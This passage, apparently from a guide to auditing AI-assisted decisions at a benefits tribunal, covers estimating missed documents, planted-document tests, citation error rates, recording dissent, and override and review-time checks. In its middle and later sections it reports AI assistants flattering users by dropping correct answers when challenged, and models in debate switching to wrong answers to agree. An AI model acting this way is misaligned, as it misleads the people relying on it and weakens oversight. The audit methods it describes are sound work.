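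The lists also help to locate a fault. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that search documents before answering, separates cases where the answer never reached the model from cases where it did. It reports that in pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer even though the answer was in the text it had retrieved, so a better search would not have fixed them.

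Negative provenance has a serious gap because it covers only what the search found. Letters that the search didn't match and pages that the software couldn't read appear on none of the lists. The tribunal can detect unread pages by comparing the number of pages in the file with the number in the index, but it needs another search to find unmatched letters.

The lists also don't cover what the model writes. A passage can be on the "used" list even if nothing from it appears in the summary, so somebody has to compare the passages with the summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes such a comparison for sworn testimony taken before a trial. It is done fact by fact, to show a lawyer what the summary omits and which of its claims lack support.

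### Searching twice and counting the overlap

A second search can reveal what the first one missed, and the overlap between them can be used to estimate how much both missed. Statisticians call this capture–recapture. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to counts of fish in 1896 and waterfowl in 1930. A researcher marks the animals in one catch, releases them and makes a second catch. If few animals in the second catch have marks, most of the population has probably escaped both catches.

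Suppose the tribunal's tool finds 40 relevant documents in a batch of files. A reader who hasn't seen its results finds 30, of which 24 are also on the tool's list. The tool therefore found 24 of the reader's 30, or 80 per cent. If it found 80 per cent of all the relevant documents, its 40 must come from a total of about 50:

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together, the tool and the reader found 46 different documents (40 + 30 − 24), so both missed about four.

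With numbers this small, chance matters. Webster and Kemp derive a formula that allows for it:

(40 − 24 + 1) × (30 − 24 + 1) ÷ 24 ≈ 5

The standard deviation is about 3.4, so the number missed could plausibly be one or ten. The estimate is more precise when the overlap is large. In a medical review that Webster and Kemp examined, two authors searched about 8,000 papers. One found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, with 171 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about four missed papers out of roughly 275, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

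The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, that every relevant document is equally easy to find, and that both searchers mean the same thing by "relevant". The reader must therefore work without seeing the tool's results, and should use a different method, such as going through the file page by page. Running the same AI tool again isn't enough. The two runs may look independent because their results differ, but both will miss any document the tool can't reach. Ettien, Downing and colleagues found in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026) that when librarians gave identical prompts to six AI tools in 2024, most of the tools showed different people different articles.

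The estimate will be too low if the tool and the reader miss the same documents. Suppose the batch also contains ten handwritten letters that neither can make out. The true total is then 60, but the counts remain 40, 30 and 24, so the estimate is still 50. The estimate can also be too high. If the reader concentrates on handwriting because the tool handles typed pages, they will find few of the same documents, even if together they find everything.

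With more than two searches, an auditor can use Chao's estimator, which compares the number of documents that exactly one search found with the number that exactly two found. If many documents were found only once, many others probably remain unseen. The estimated number missed is the square of the first figure divided by twice the second. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) tested this with five programs searching 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant. After 500 documents, the programs had found 92 relevant ones, including 40 that only one program had found and 33 that two had found. The formula gives 40² ÷ 66, or about 24 more, for a total of 116 and a 95 per cent interval of 103 to 145. The estimate is close to the true total of 120, but the method tends to underestimate when some documents are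 harder to find than others.

Estimates of how many articles a search missed can depend heavily on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models that estimated 82 and 127 missing articles for the same medical review. An auditor should therefore treat a high estimate as good evidence that a search is failing, but a low one as weak evidence that it is sound.

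The missed documents can be more useful than the estimate. *Modular literature review* reports a test of its method in which 29 extra searches produced 25 records. Only four were relevant studies that the review would probably have missed otherwise. One had been missed because of a screening mistake, one didn't mention its control group, and one left the relevant outcomes out of its abstract. The researchers found no reason for the fourth, a study still in progress. Better screening would have caught the mistake, but only a search of full articles would have caught the study with the incomplete abstract.

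### Planting documents in test copies

A planted-document test measures whether the tool finds something that the auditor already knows is relevant. The tribunal could run one as follows:

1. Copy a set of closed files to a separate test system and remove the names.
2. Add one relevant letter to each copy, varying its position, wording, language and handwriting.
3. Run the tool with the same settings that staff use.
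4. Record where each letter drops out, whether in scanning, in the search, at the cut-off or in the summary.

The auditor should never plant a document in a live file. A panel could decide a real appeal on a false letter, and the letter could stay in the appellant's record for years.

If the tool finds 57 of 60 planted letters, its estimated success rate is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 86 to 99. Even if it finds all 60, it could be missing up to about 5 per cent of such letters.

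The main assumption is that the planted letters are as hard to find as the real ones. An auditor who writes them may use the words the tool looks for. Real letters from other closed files are better, but the auditor can only borrow letters that somebody has already found. The tribunal also needs to keep the test letters secret and replace them regularly, or the vendor could adjust the tool to find those particular letters.

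Bron and colleagues describe an older procedure, called the target method, that avoids artificial documents. Reviewers read documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones. They then start the search again without telling the program about those ten, and continue until it has found them all. Because the ten are chosen at random, they include difficult documents in roughly the same proportion as the full set of relevant documents. The disadvantage is the amount of reading, since reviewers must read about 1,000 documents to find ten if one in a hundred is relevant.

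### Removing or restoring one document

The tests so far show whether a document is missing but not whether it would have made a difference. To find out, an auditor can remove or restore one document, repeat the decision and compare the results.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested how leaving out evidence affected Decision2Care, a program that diagnoses emergency patients. At each step the program gives a probability for every option instead of writing text, and a full diagnosis takes about two seconds, so it can be repeated quickly. It was right in 86.5 per cent of 546 past admissions. Bao and colleagues then left out the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that doctors measure to diagnose pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Accuracy for patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging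 reports or the routine blood tests did not change accuracy for these patients.

They also examined the four cases where the program had been confident and wrong, and traced each error to a single imaging report. A list of citations can't reliably show which evidence influenced an answer. As *ProvenAI* (2026) points out, a model that receives ten passages and cites two may still have drawn on the other eight.

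The test assumes that nothing else changes between runs. Decision2Care is stable enough, because its accuracy stayed between 85.9 and 87.0 per cent over five runs, and rewording or reordering its questions changed it by at most about two points. With a less stable system, the auditor should first repeat the decision several times without changing anything, to see how much the answer varies.

Removing documents one at a time can also hide their importance. If two letters describe the same disability, the decision may stay the same when either one is removed but change when both are, so the auditor should also remove related documents together.

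The test is harder with people, who can't forget a letter they have read. The tribunal would have to give the complete file to a new panel. But two panels sometimes reach different decisions from the same file, so a second new panel should decide the case from the original, incomplete file as a control.

A version of this test also works for research reviews. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* simulates narrower versions of the searches behind completed medical reviews, for example by keeping only the studies that appear in PubMed, a free database of medical research. The simulation assumes that a searcher would find every relevant study in PubMed, so it probably understates how much a real search would miss.

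### Comparing the spread of sources

A new tool can also change which kinds of evidence an institution relies on, and this may be hard to see in individual cases. One way to measure the change is to calculate the effective number of sources. The auditor squares each source's share of the citations, adds the squares and divides one by the total.

Suppose that before the tribunal started using its tool, panels cited the benefits agency's assessments, family doctors' letters, hospital reports and appellants' own statements equally often. The effective number of sources is then 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4. After the tribunal starts using the tool, 70 per cent of citations are to the agency's assessments and 10 per cent to each of the others. The panels still use four kinds of source, but the effective number falls to 1 ÷ (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9.

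A fall like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the tool is at fault. The assessments may have improved, or the tribunal may have received a different mix of appeals. The auditor can rule out the mix as the explanation by running the old and new methods on the same cases.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above the search results, with the top five ordinary results for the same question. It covered 3,611 health questions, put to Google in September 2026. The overviews cited only 44.4 per cent of the top-five pages. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

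Overviews that cited anything had 8.5 sources on average, so by a simple count users would have seemed to be getting broader evidence. The effective number could also be misleading, because it measures only how evenly the citations are spread, so five websites that repeat one press release count as five sources.

### Harmless and material omissions

An omission is material if the missing evidence would have changed the decision or its stated reasons. Many omissions are harmless, such as leaving out a third copy of a prescription list.

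Suppose two reviewers read 100 randomly chosen tribunal files in full and compare them with what the panels received. In 18 files, the panel didn't have a relevant document. The tribunal restores those documents and gives the 18 files to new panels, and three of the decisions change. The estimated rate of changed decisions is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. For 10,000 appeals a year, that interval corresponds to about 60 to 850 cases that would be decided differently if the panels had the missing documents.

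If the result stays the same in four more files but the panels have to change their reasons, the rate of material omissions is 7 per cent. The audit should report both figures, because an appellant who lost for a bad reason may have a different case on further appeal.

The three changed decisions might also be due to chance. If two panels given identical papers disagree in 10 per cent of cases, three or more of the 18 results would change about 27 per cent of the time even if none of the missing documents mattered, which is why the control panels are necessary. The auditor can also check whether the new panel's reasons rely on the restored document. The document should be in its normal place in the file, without a label, because a panel that knows which document was missing may give it too much weight.

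The 15 files where the result didn't change still matter, because a search that drops a duplicate letter in one file may drop the only medical evidence in another. If most of the 18 missing documents are scans, for example, the tribunal has found a fault worth fixing, even though it has so far affected few results.

### The quality of the evidence the decision relied on

A panel can have every relevant document and still rely on a poor one. For each source behind an important finding, the auditor should ask how its author could know the facts, whether the source is independent of the others, and whether it supports the statement that cites it.

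An auditor can judge a source's credibility partly by visible signs. Agnoli and colleagues scored web pages on six criteria, including whether a page names a qualified author, gives its references and dates, and discloses its funding. The pages that the AI Overviews cited scored lower than ordinary search results on four of the six. These signs are quick to check, but a page can have all of them and still be wrong. At the tribunal, the auditor would check whether the author of a report examined the appellant, and how long ago.

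An accurate source can still have an interest in the outcome. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a company that compares its product with its rivals'. The specifications may be correct, but a summary that doesn't say who made the comparison makes it look independent.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, set out when an auditor can count this as a fault. The auditor needs evidence that the relationship exists, that the answer used the source and that the relationship matters to the claim, as well as evidence of whether the answer disclosed it. If any of that evidence is missing, the case stays "unresolved", and the auditor may not assume that the source is independent. Zhou and colleagues tested their rules only on artificial records, which shows that a program can apply them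 consistently but not that it can detect hidden interests. At the tribunal, a common problem may be that reports repeat each other. If two reports copy their account of an illness from a third, the panel has only one source for that account.

Citations can fail in several ways. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identify five types of error from real court filings:

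- the cited case doesn't exist
- the name and the reference belong to different cases
- the page number is wrong
- the quotation doesn't match the original
- the case is real but doesn't support the claim

A database search will reveal an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to see whether it supports the claim it's cited for. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for something it didn't support.

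### How accurate AI citations are now

No single error rate describes AI legal research. Williams found that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the failures are or how easily a lawyer would notice them. In 2024 tests, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, a widely quoted result that is now out of date.

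Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's citations were invented or had the wrong case name. That share fell to 1.23 per cent in a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models. The count leaves out real cases that don't support the claim they were cited for, so the full error rate was probably higher.

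Demir more recently tested what models do when the right authority isn't available. Each of the 5,314 questions asks which of several holdings, or points of law, a court cited a case for. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with a wrong one and made "none of these" the right answer. Six text-generating models chose a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. Four "decision models", which return a probability for each option, did so in 30 to 61 per cent. The most cautious of them also rejected the correct holding in 26 per cent of the questions where it was present.

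Most of these were low-cost models run on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better. However, Chatrath and colleagues saw the same tendency in tests on hospital records, where all 16 systems were more likely to give a firm verdict when they should have withheld one than to withhold one when a firm verdict was right.

Demir also tried using one model to check another. When the test accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of questions. However, the share of questions sent to people for unnecessary review rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent.

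In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three legal AI products with lawyers on 200 ordinary legal research questions about US law. The four AI products scored within four points of one another and matched or beat the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The comparison did not include the market-leading products, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The overall scores also don't show how often an answer left out a case that should have decided the question.

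Automated citation checkers help, but people still have to review their warnings. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and added some false AI-written statements about real cases. A checker that used GPT-5 with legal search tools caught 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its scores imply that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It caught only 52.8 per cent of the wrong page numbers. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) finds that the reported error rate also depends on how complete the reference database is, since a real case missing from it can look invented.

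In medicine, specialist search tools seem to do better on accuracy than on completeness. In *Promise or Precaution* (2026), 11 clinicians in six countries tested OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for health professionals. In 80 evaluations, they rated about 88 per cent of its answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave it 73 per cent for comprehensiveness. The sample was small, and the study's authors did the rating. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, completeness and source quality. Such comparisons don't give an error rate for any of the tools.

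Google's publicly available AI Overviews did much worse. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited page supported only 56.7 per cent of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8 per cent were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. The overviews earned 54.2 per cent of the points for accuracy and 21.6 per cent of those for completeness, based on criteria that physicians had written for each question.

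Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how accurate an overview was and how well its citations supported it. An auditor who checks only the citations could therefore approve an overview that is wrong or leaves out most of what a patient needs to know.

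## Checking how disagreement was handled, among people and with the machine

A panel can have every relevant document and still reach a wrong decision because it ignored an objection from the one member who understood them. Tests for missing evidence won't detect this, since the file is complete. The auditor has to find out how the institution handled the objection, whether or not the objector turned out to be right. The same applies when a person objects to a program's recommendation instead of a colleague's view.

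### What the auditor should be able to find

| Question | Where to look | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who disagreed? | Votes, drafts, emails, override logs | "Some members had concerns" |
| On what ground? | The objector's own words | An objection with no reason attached |
| Did people write down their views before the discussion? | Dated notes or forms | Every form dates from after the meeting |
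| Did the objection reach the decision-maker? | Briefing papers and their recipients | It went no further than the secretary |
| What answer did it get? | Written reasons, later drafts | Thanks, but no reply on the substance |
| What happened to the objector? | Appraisals, postings, committee lists | Objectors leave the committee early |

Views written down beforehand matter because people tend to go along with a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately.

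Suppose each member of a benefits tribunal's panels notes a provisional view before the panel meets. Over 100 appeals, the notes show a split in 30, but the decisions record a dissent in only two. People often change their minds for good reasons, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The auditor could pick some of the other 28 cases and ask the members who gave way, in confidence, why they did. An argument or a page of the file would be a good reason, but pressure from a chair who wanted to finish by four would not.

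An institution that punishes objectors will soon have few for an auditor to count. Niu retells a story from the Qin dynasty court in China, where the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted the last group, and the others learned not to contradict him. Modern officials who object are more likely to risk a reputation for being obstructive than prosecution. It is hard to prove that objecting damaged their careers, because most institutions have too few objectors for an auditor to compare reliably with their colleagues.

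### Procedures that keep dissent on the record

| Procedure | When the objection arrives | Does anyone have to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial dissent | With the ruling, after colleagues have seen a draft | No, though the majority often does |
| Minority report | With the committee's report | Usually not |
| US State Department Dissent Channel | At any stage of a policy | Yes, the department's policy planners |
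| Nuclear regulator's non-concurrence | While a document is still a draft | Yes, before approval |
| Nuclear regulator's differing professional opinion | After the agency has settled its position | Yes, after a panel review, with an appeal |

Judges who dissent publish their reasons under their own names, but courts still record less disagreement than there is. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) found that judges on US federal appeal courts dissent less often where caseloads are heavier. They also found that a dissent makes the majority's opinion longer, which makes more work for colleagues, and that later courts rarely cite dissents. A judge who disagrees may therefore decide that dissenting isn't worth the effort.

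Minority reports give committee members a similar right. The US House of Representatives lets members attach dissenting views to a committee's report, and the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines publishes its members' divergent positions with their reasons. In both cases, members write their dissent only after the majority has made up its mind.

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send objections past their immediate superiors. The rules promise a reply and forbid reprisals. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse, which it did a month later. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said he had read the cable and replied. The department resisted showing it to Congress, arguing that publicity would deter future dissenters, and didn't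 let committee members read a redacted copy until 2023. This secrecy can protect objectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reply dealt with the warning. Objectors aren't always protected, either. After about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against the 2017 travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should accept the policy or go.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles objections to a draft differently from objections to a settled position. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur and attach the reasons, which stay with the document as it moves up the chain of approval. For a settled position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion, which is reviewed by a panel that includes someone from the objector's list of nominees. Employees who use that procedure keep their right to take safety concerns to the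 inspector general or Congress.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission arguing that the reactors should shut down until their operator showed they could withstand shaking from nearby faults. An agency panel disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in 2014. A process audit could pass that decision, because the agency recorded the objection, examined it and answered it.

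Attaching objections to drafts is the best of these models for most institutions, because the person who signs the document has to see the dissent while it can still affect the decision. But the number of objections filed doesn't show how much disagreement there is. NRC staff filed no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, and the agency had about 3,000 employees by the end of that period. Staff may have settled most disputes informally, as the agency encourages them to, or been afraid to file. The NRC has since studied staff concerns about the procedures and drafted changes to address the most common ones.

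### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), on how Britain prepared for a pandemic, found that officials, experts and ministers had shared a belief that the country was well prepared. They had planned almost entirely for influenza and had given little thought to whether measures such as lockdowns would work. Public Health England had planned only for outbreaks of a few hundred cases.

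Many witnesses to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think alike about the same things, though two rejected that explanation. The Inquiry partly accepted it but pointed out that the word only describes a result. It concluded that either nobody had thought of the problems it examined, or somebody had and couldn't get enough other people to act. These are very different faults, and an auditor can't tell which occurred if the institution kept no record of objections.

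Ministers could have asked more questions. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, described a 2016 exercise in which he was asked to approve emptying the country's intensive care beds, supposedly to save more lives. He refused, and officials then wrote new rules for such decisions. Hunt also said William Hague, as foreign secretary, had told officials to inform him whenever they disagreed with one another. The Inquiry wants "tell me about the debate" to become a routine request.

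During the pandemic, the main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose official written output was consensus minutes. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on decisions taken during the pandemic, Hallett (2025) found that these minutes left out potentially significant minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised one of SAGE's subgroups, thought this gave ministers too few options and steered them towards one course of action.

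Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, replied that the minutes were not the only channel. He and the chief scientific adviser described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and officials from government departments sat in on SAGE meetings. But the briefings helped only the people who attended or received an account of them, and it isn't clear that the officials felt able to challenge the minutes.

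Whitty's deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, gave a better reason for consensus. If ministers received several competing opinions, he argued, they would ask the chief medical officer which one to believe, and the decision would then rest on one person's view. Hallett concluded that the system had worked on balance, and that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long. That is a good argument for giving ministers a central view, but adding a short note of the main objection and the reason for it would probably have caused little delay.

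Even perfect minutes would not have shown an auditor that SAGE's modellers were holding back of their own accord. John Edmunds, who worked on the modelling, said his subgroup was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Advisers also rarely learned what became of their work, which one said seemed to vanish into a "black hole". A dissenter therefore couldn't tell whether ministers had rejected an objection or never seen it.

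In its reply, the UK Government (2026) promised to refresh its register of experts, broaden the selection of advisers, and publish SAGE's minutes in future emergencies "as and when appropriate". Publishing the minutes will reveal disagreement only if they record it.

### Real dissenters and appointed ones

The Inquiry also recommended red teams, groups from outside an organisation that challenge its plans. It advised that these teams include people who are good at critical thinking but have no knowledge of the subject. It found that some earlier challenge groups had little say in what they examined.

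Appointing a critic is easier than waiting for somebody to object, but it may work less well. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared people who faced a genuine dissenter with people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. They also varied what the others knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. People who faced the genuine dissenter went on to produce more and better solutions than any other group. A companion study, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001), found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held.

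Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found something similar with 201 employees and managers who discussed an investment decision. Groups whose members really disagreed looked for information in a more balanced way than groups with an appointed critic.

In other experiments, groups with an appointed critic did better than groups without one. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations on business cases than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier. An auditor should therefore give an institution some credit for appointing a critic, but check whether the critic ever changes a decision. If a red team has raised objections at 50 meetings and no plan has changed, its role is probably ceremonial.

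In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups make decisions with the help of an AI system's recommendations. In some groups, a language model argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. Arguing against the recommendation seemed to help groups judge when to rely on the AI, without adding much to their workload. The finding is tentative, and the participants were volunteers in an experiment, not officials with a backlog of work.

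Niu would make such criticism compulsory. A reviewer would receive a counter-case with each important output and have to record a decision between them. Dissent would then appear in every file without anyone needing the courage to raise it. Nobody has tested the proposal, and experiments on devil's advocates suggest that people may dismiss an objection they know to be automatic. An auditor could still check whether the recorded replies address the facts of each case or repeat the same sentence in hundreds of files.

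The counter-case also has to draw on the whole file. If the critic reads only the summary that the panel read, it will also miss the letter on page 212 of the appellant's file.

### How software removes disagreement

A machine-written summary of a meeting, like a secretary's minutes, can omit an objection. For example, the sentence "the committee discussed safety and supported approval" may be true but leave out two members' argument that the trial was too short to detect a side effect.

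*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models on reviews, social media posts and transcripts in which different groups expressed different views. Both the models' summaries and the human-written ones under-represented some groups.

A system designed to preserve dissent can do better. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a model to draft a shared statement for a group, collect the members' criticisms and revise the draft. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the successful statements included points from dissenters. The model was given the dissenters' written criticisms, whereas a program that summarises a meeting has to identify dissent in the discussion.

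A second problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants of the time often gave up correct answers when a user challenged them. If a panel member asks "doesn't this evidence support a refusal?", a sycophantic model will help make the case for refusal. The auditor can take real questions from the logs, reword each to favour the opposite side, and run both versions. If the model agrees both that a file supports refusing the appeal and that it supports allowing it, its agreement has no value as a second opinion.

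Some institutions ask several models and accept the majority's answer. If three models are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. If they make the same errors, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

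Letting the models discuss the case can make their answers worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models in a debate often abandoned right answers for wrong ones because they favoured agreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the same warning about panels of AI judges in medicine. They recommend reporting how often the judges make the same errors, measured against labels that clinicians produced independently. An auditor should also ask for the answer each model gave before it saw the others'.

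### Counting the minority arguments that survive

An institution can measure how much disagreement its summaries lose:

1. Two people read the transcript or the consultation responses without seeing the summary. They list each distinct argument with its reason, counting it once however many people made it.
2. They mark as "minority" every argument against the position that most participants took, and any that only a handful of people made.
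3. A third person receives the list without those marks and looks for each argument in the summary. It survives only if its reason does, so "some members raised concerns" doesn't count.
4. The auditor compares the survival rates of minority and majority arguments, and does the same for summaries of equal length that people wrote.

Suppose an advisory committee tests 20 meetings in this way.

| | In the transcripts | Survived in the software's summaries | Survived in the secretary's minutes |
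|---|---|---|---|
| Majority arguments | 80 | 72 (90%) | 68 (85%) |
| Minority arguments | 60 | 33 (55%) | 42 (70%) |
| All arguments | 140 | 105 (75%) | 110 (79%) |

The overall rates are close, so a general check of completeness would show little difference between the two. But the software kept more of the majority's arguments and fewer of the minority's. With only 60 minority arguments, a gap of 15 percentage points could be due to chance. The committee would need about 160 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

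The auditor should count the arguments missing from the summary and read them to see which omissions were material. The auditor should also note any objection in the summary that nobody made, since a model told to include dissent may invent objections.

### Rejecting the machine's recommendation

Overriding a machine's recommendation is a form of dissent. The auditor can ask who overrode it and why, whether the reason reached anyone who could correct the program, and whether the reviewer suffered for it. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary expected staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who strayed risked discipline. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage. If the report is right, a low override rate there would be better evidence of pressure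 to meet the target than of the algorithm's accuracy. Where the law forbids overrides, as with Australia's aged-care tool, an auditor can't use the rate to judge whether staff agree with the tool.

Suppose a reviewer at the tribunal rejects 2 of the program's 400 recommendations. If 5 per cent of the 400 were wrong, there were 20 errors, and the reviewer missed at least 18 of them. But if only half a per cent were wrong, there were two errors, and the reviewer may have caught both.

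| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors in 400 | Errors that passed, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 20 | 18 |
| 10% | 40 | 38 |

A low override rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether a reviewer was careful, because a careful reviewer of a good program and a careless reviewer of a bad one can produce the same rate. A high rate doesn't show care either, since a reviewer who rejected 100 of the 400 recommendations at random would catch about five of the 20 errors and reject about 95 correct recommendations.

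To measure how often a reviewer catches wrong recommendations, the auditor takes closed appeals in which experts have established the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to some and a right one to others, and mixes them into the reviewer's ordinary work. The tribunal has to make sure that no decision on these cases goes out. If the reviewer rejects 6 of 40 wrong recommendations, the estimated catch rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 30 per cent. The correct recommendations show how often the reviewer rejects good advice. Airports already test their staff this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

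The planted errors have to be rare, or the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If the tribunal plants one error in every 100 recommendations, it needs 4,000 recommendations to include 40 planted errors, so it may have to pool the results of several reviewers.

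Override rates can't measure errors that never reach a reviewer, so the auditor has to sample what the program did not flag. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for keeping several AI tools out of the government's "high-impact" category on the ground that people review the output. One is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person. Froude, who works for a campaigning legal group, argues that the tower effectively determines where agents go. An agent who reaches the spot can reject a false alarm but won't see the people the tower missed.

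### Time per case and automation bias

Records of how long reviewers spent on each case can show that no real review took place. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx matched diagnoses with tests and picked out claims that failed the company's criteria. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches, according to a former Cigna doctor.

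Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and sped up payment for routine tests, and that the review didn't deny anyone care because it came after treatment. This may be a fair defence of the sorting, but it doesn't explain what a doctor could have judged in 1.2 seconds. Patients have sued the company.

A long review time is weaker evidence of a good review than a short time is of a bad one, because a tribunal member whose log shows two hours may have left the file open while doing something else. The auditor can consider the time together with the pages the reviewer opened and whether the reviewer caught errors planted as a test.

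Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, affects experts too. In the breast X-ray study mentioned earlier (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of even the most experienced radiologists, and reduced it more for the least experienced. The least experienced chose the right category for about 80 per cent of the images when the supposed AI suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong.

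Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent, while those given advice with none scored 85 per cent. Explanations may not help either. In a study of 457 American clinicians by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), a deliberately biased AI model lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image the model had relied on made no significant difference.

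In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, but a process audit should still detect that deference.

Making approval slower can reduce the bias. Niu proposes that for high-stakes decisions, the software should block approval until the reviewer has inspected the evidence or written a reason. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar obstacles with 199 people, such as having them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. People who faced these obstacles relied less on wrong suggestions than people who only received explanations, but they least liked the designs that helped them most. A tribunal that adds such steps should expect its staff to look for ways around them.

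### Questioning the person responsible

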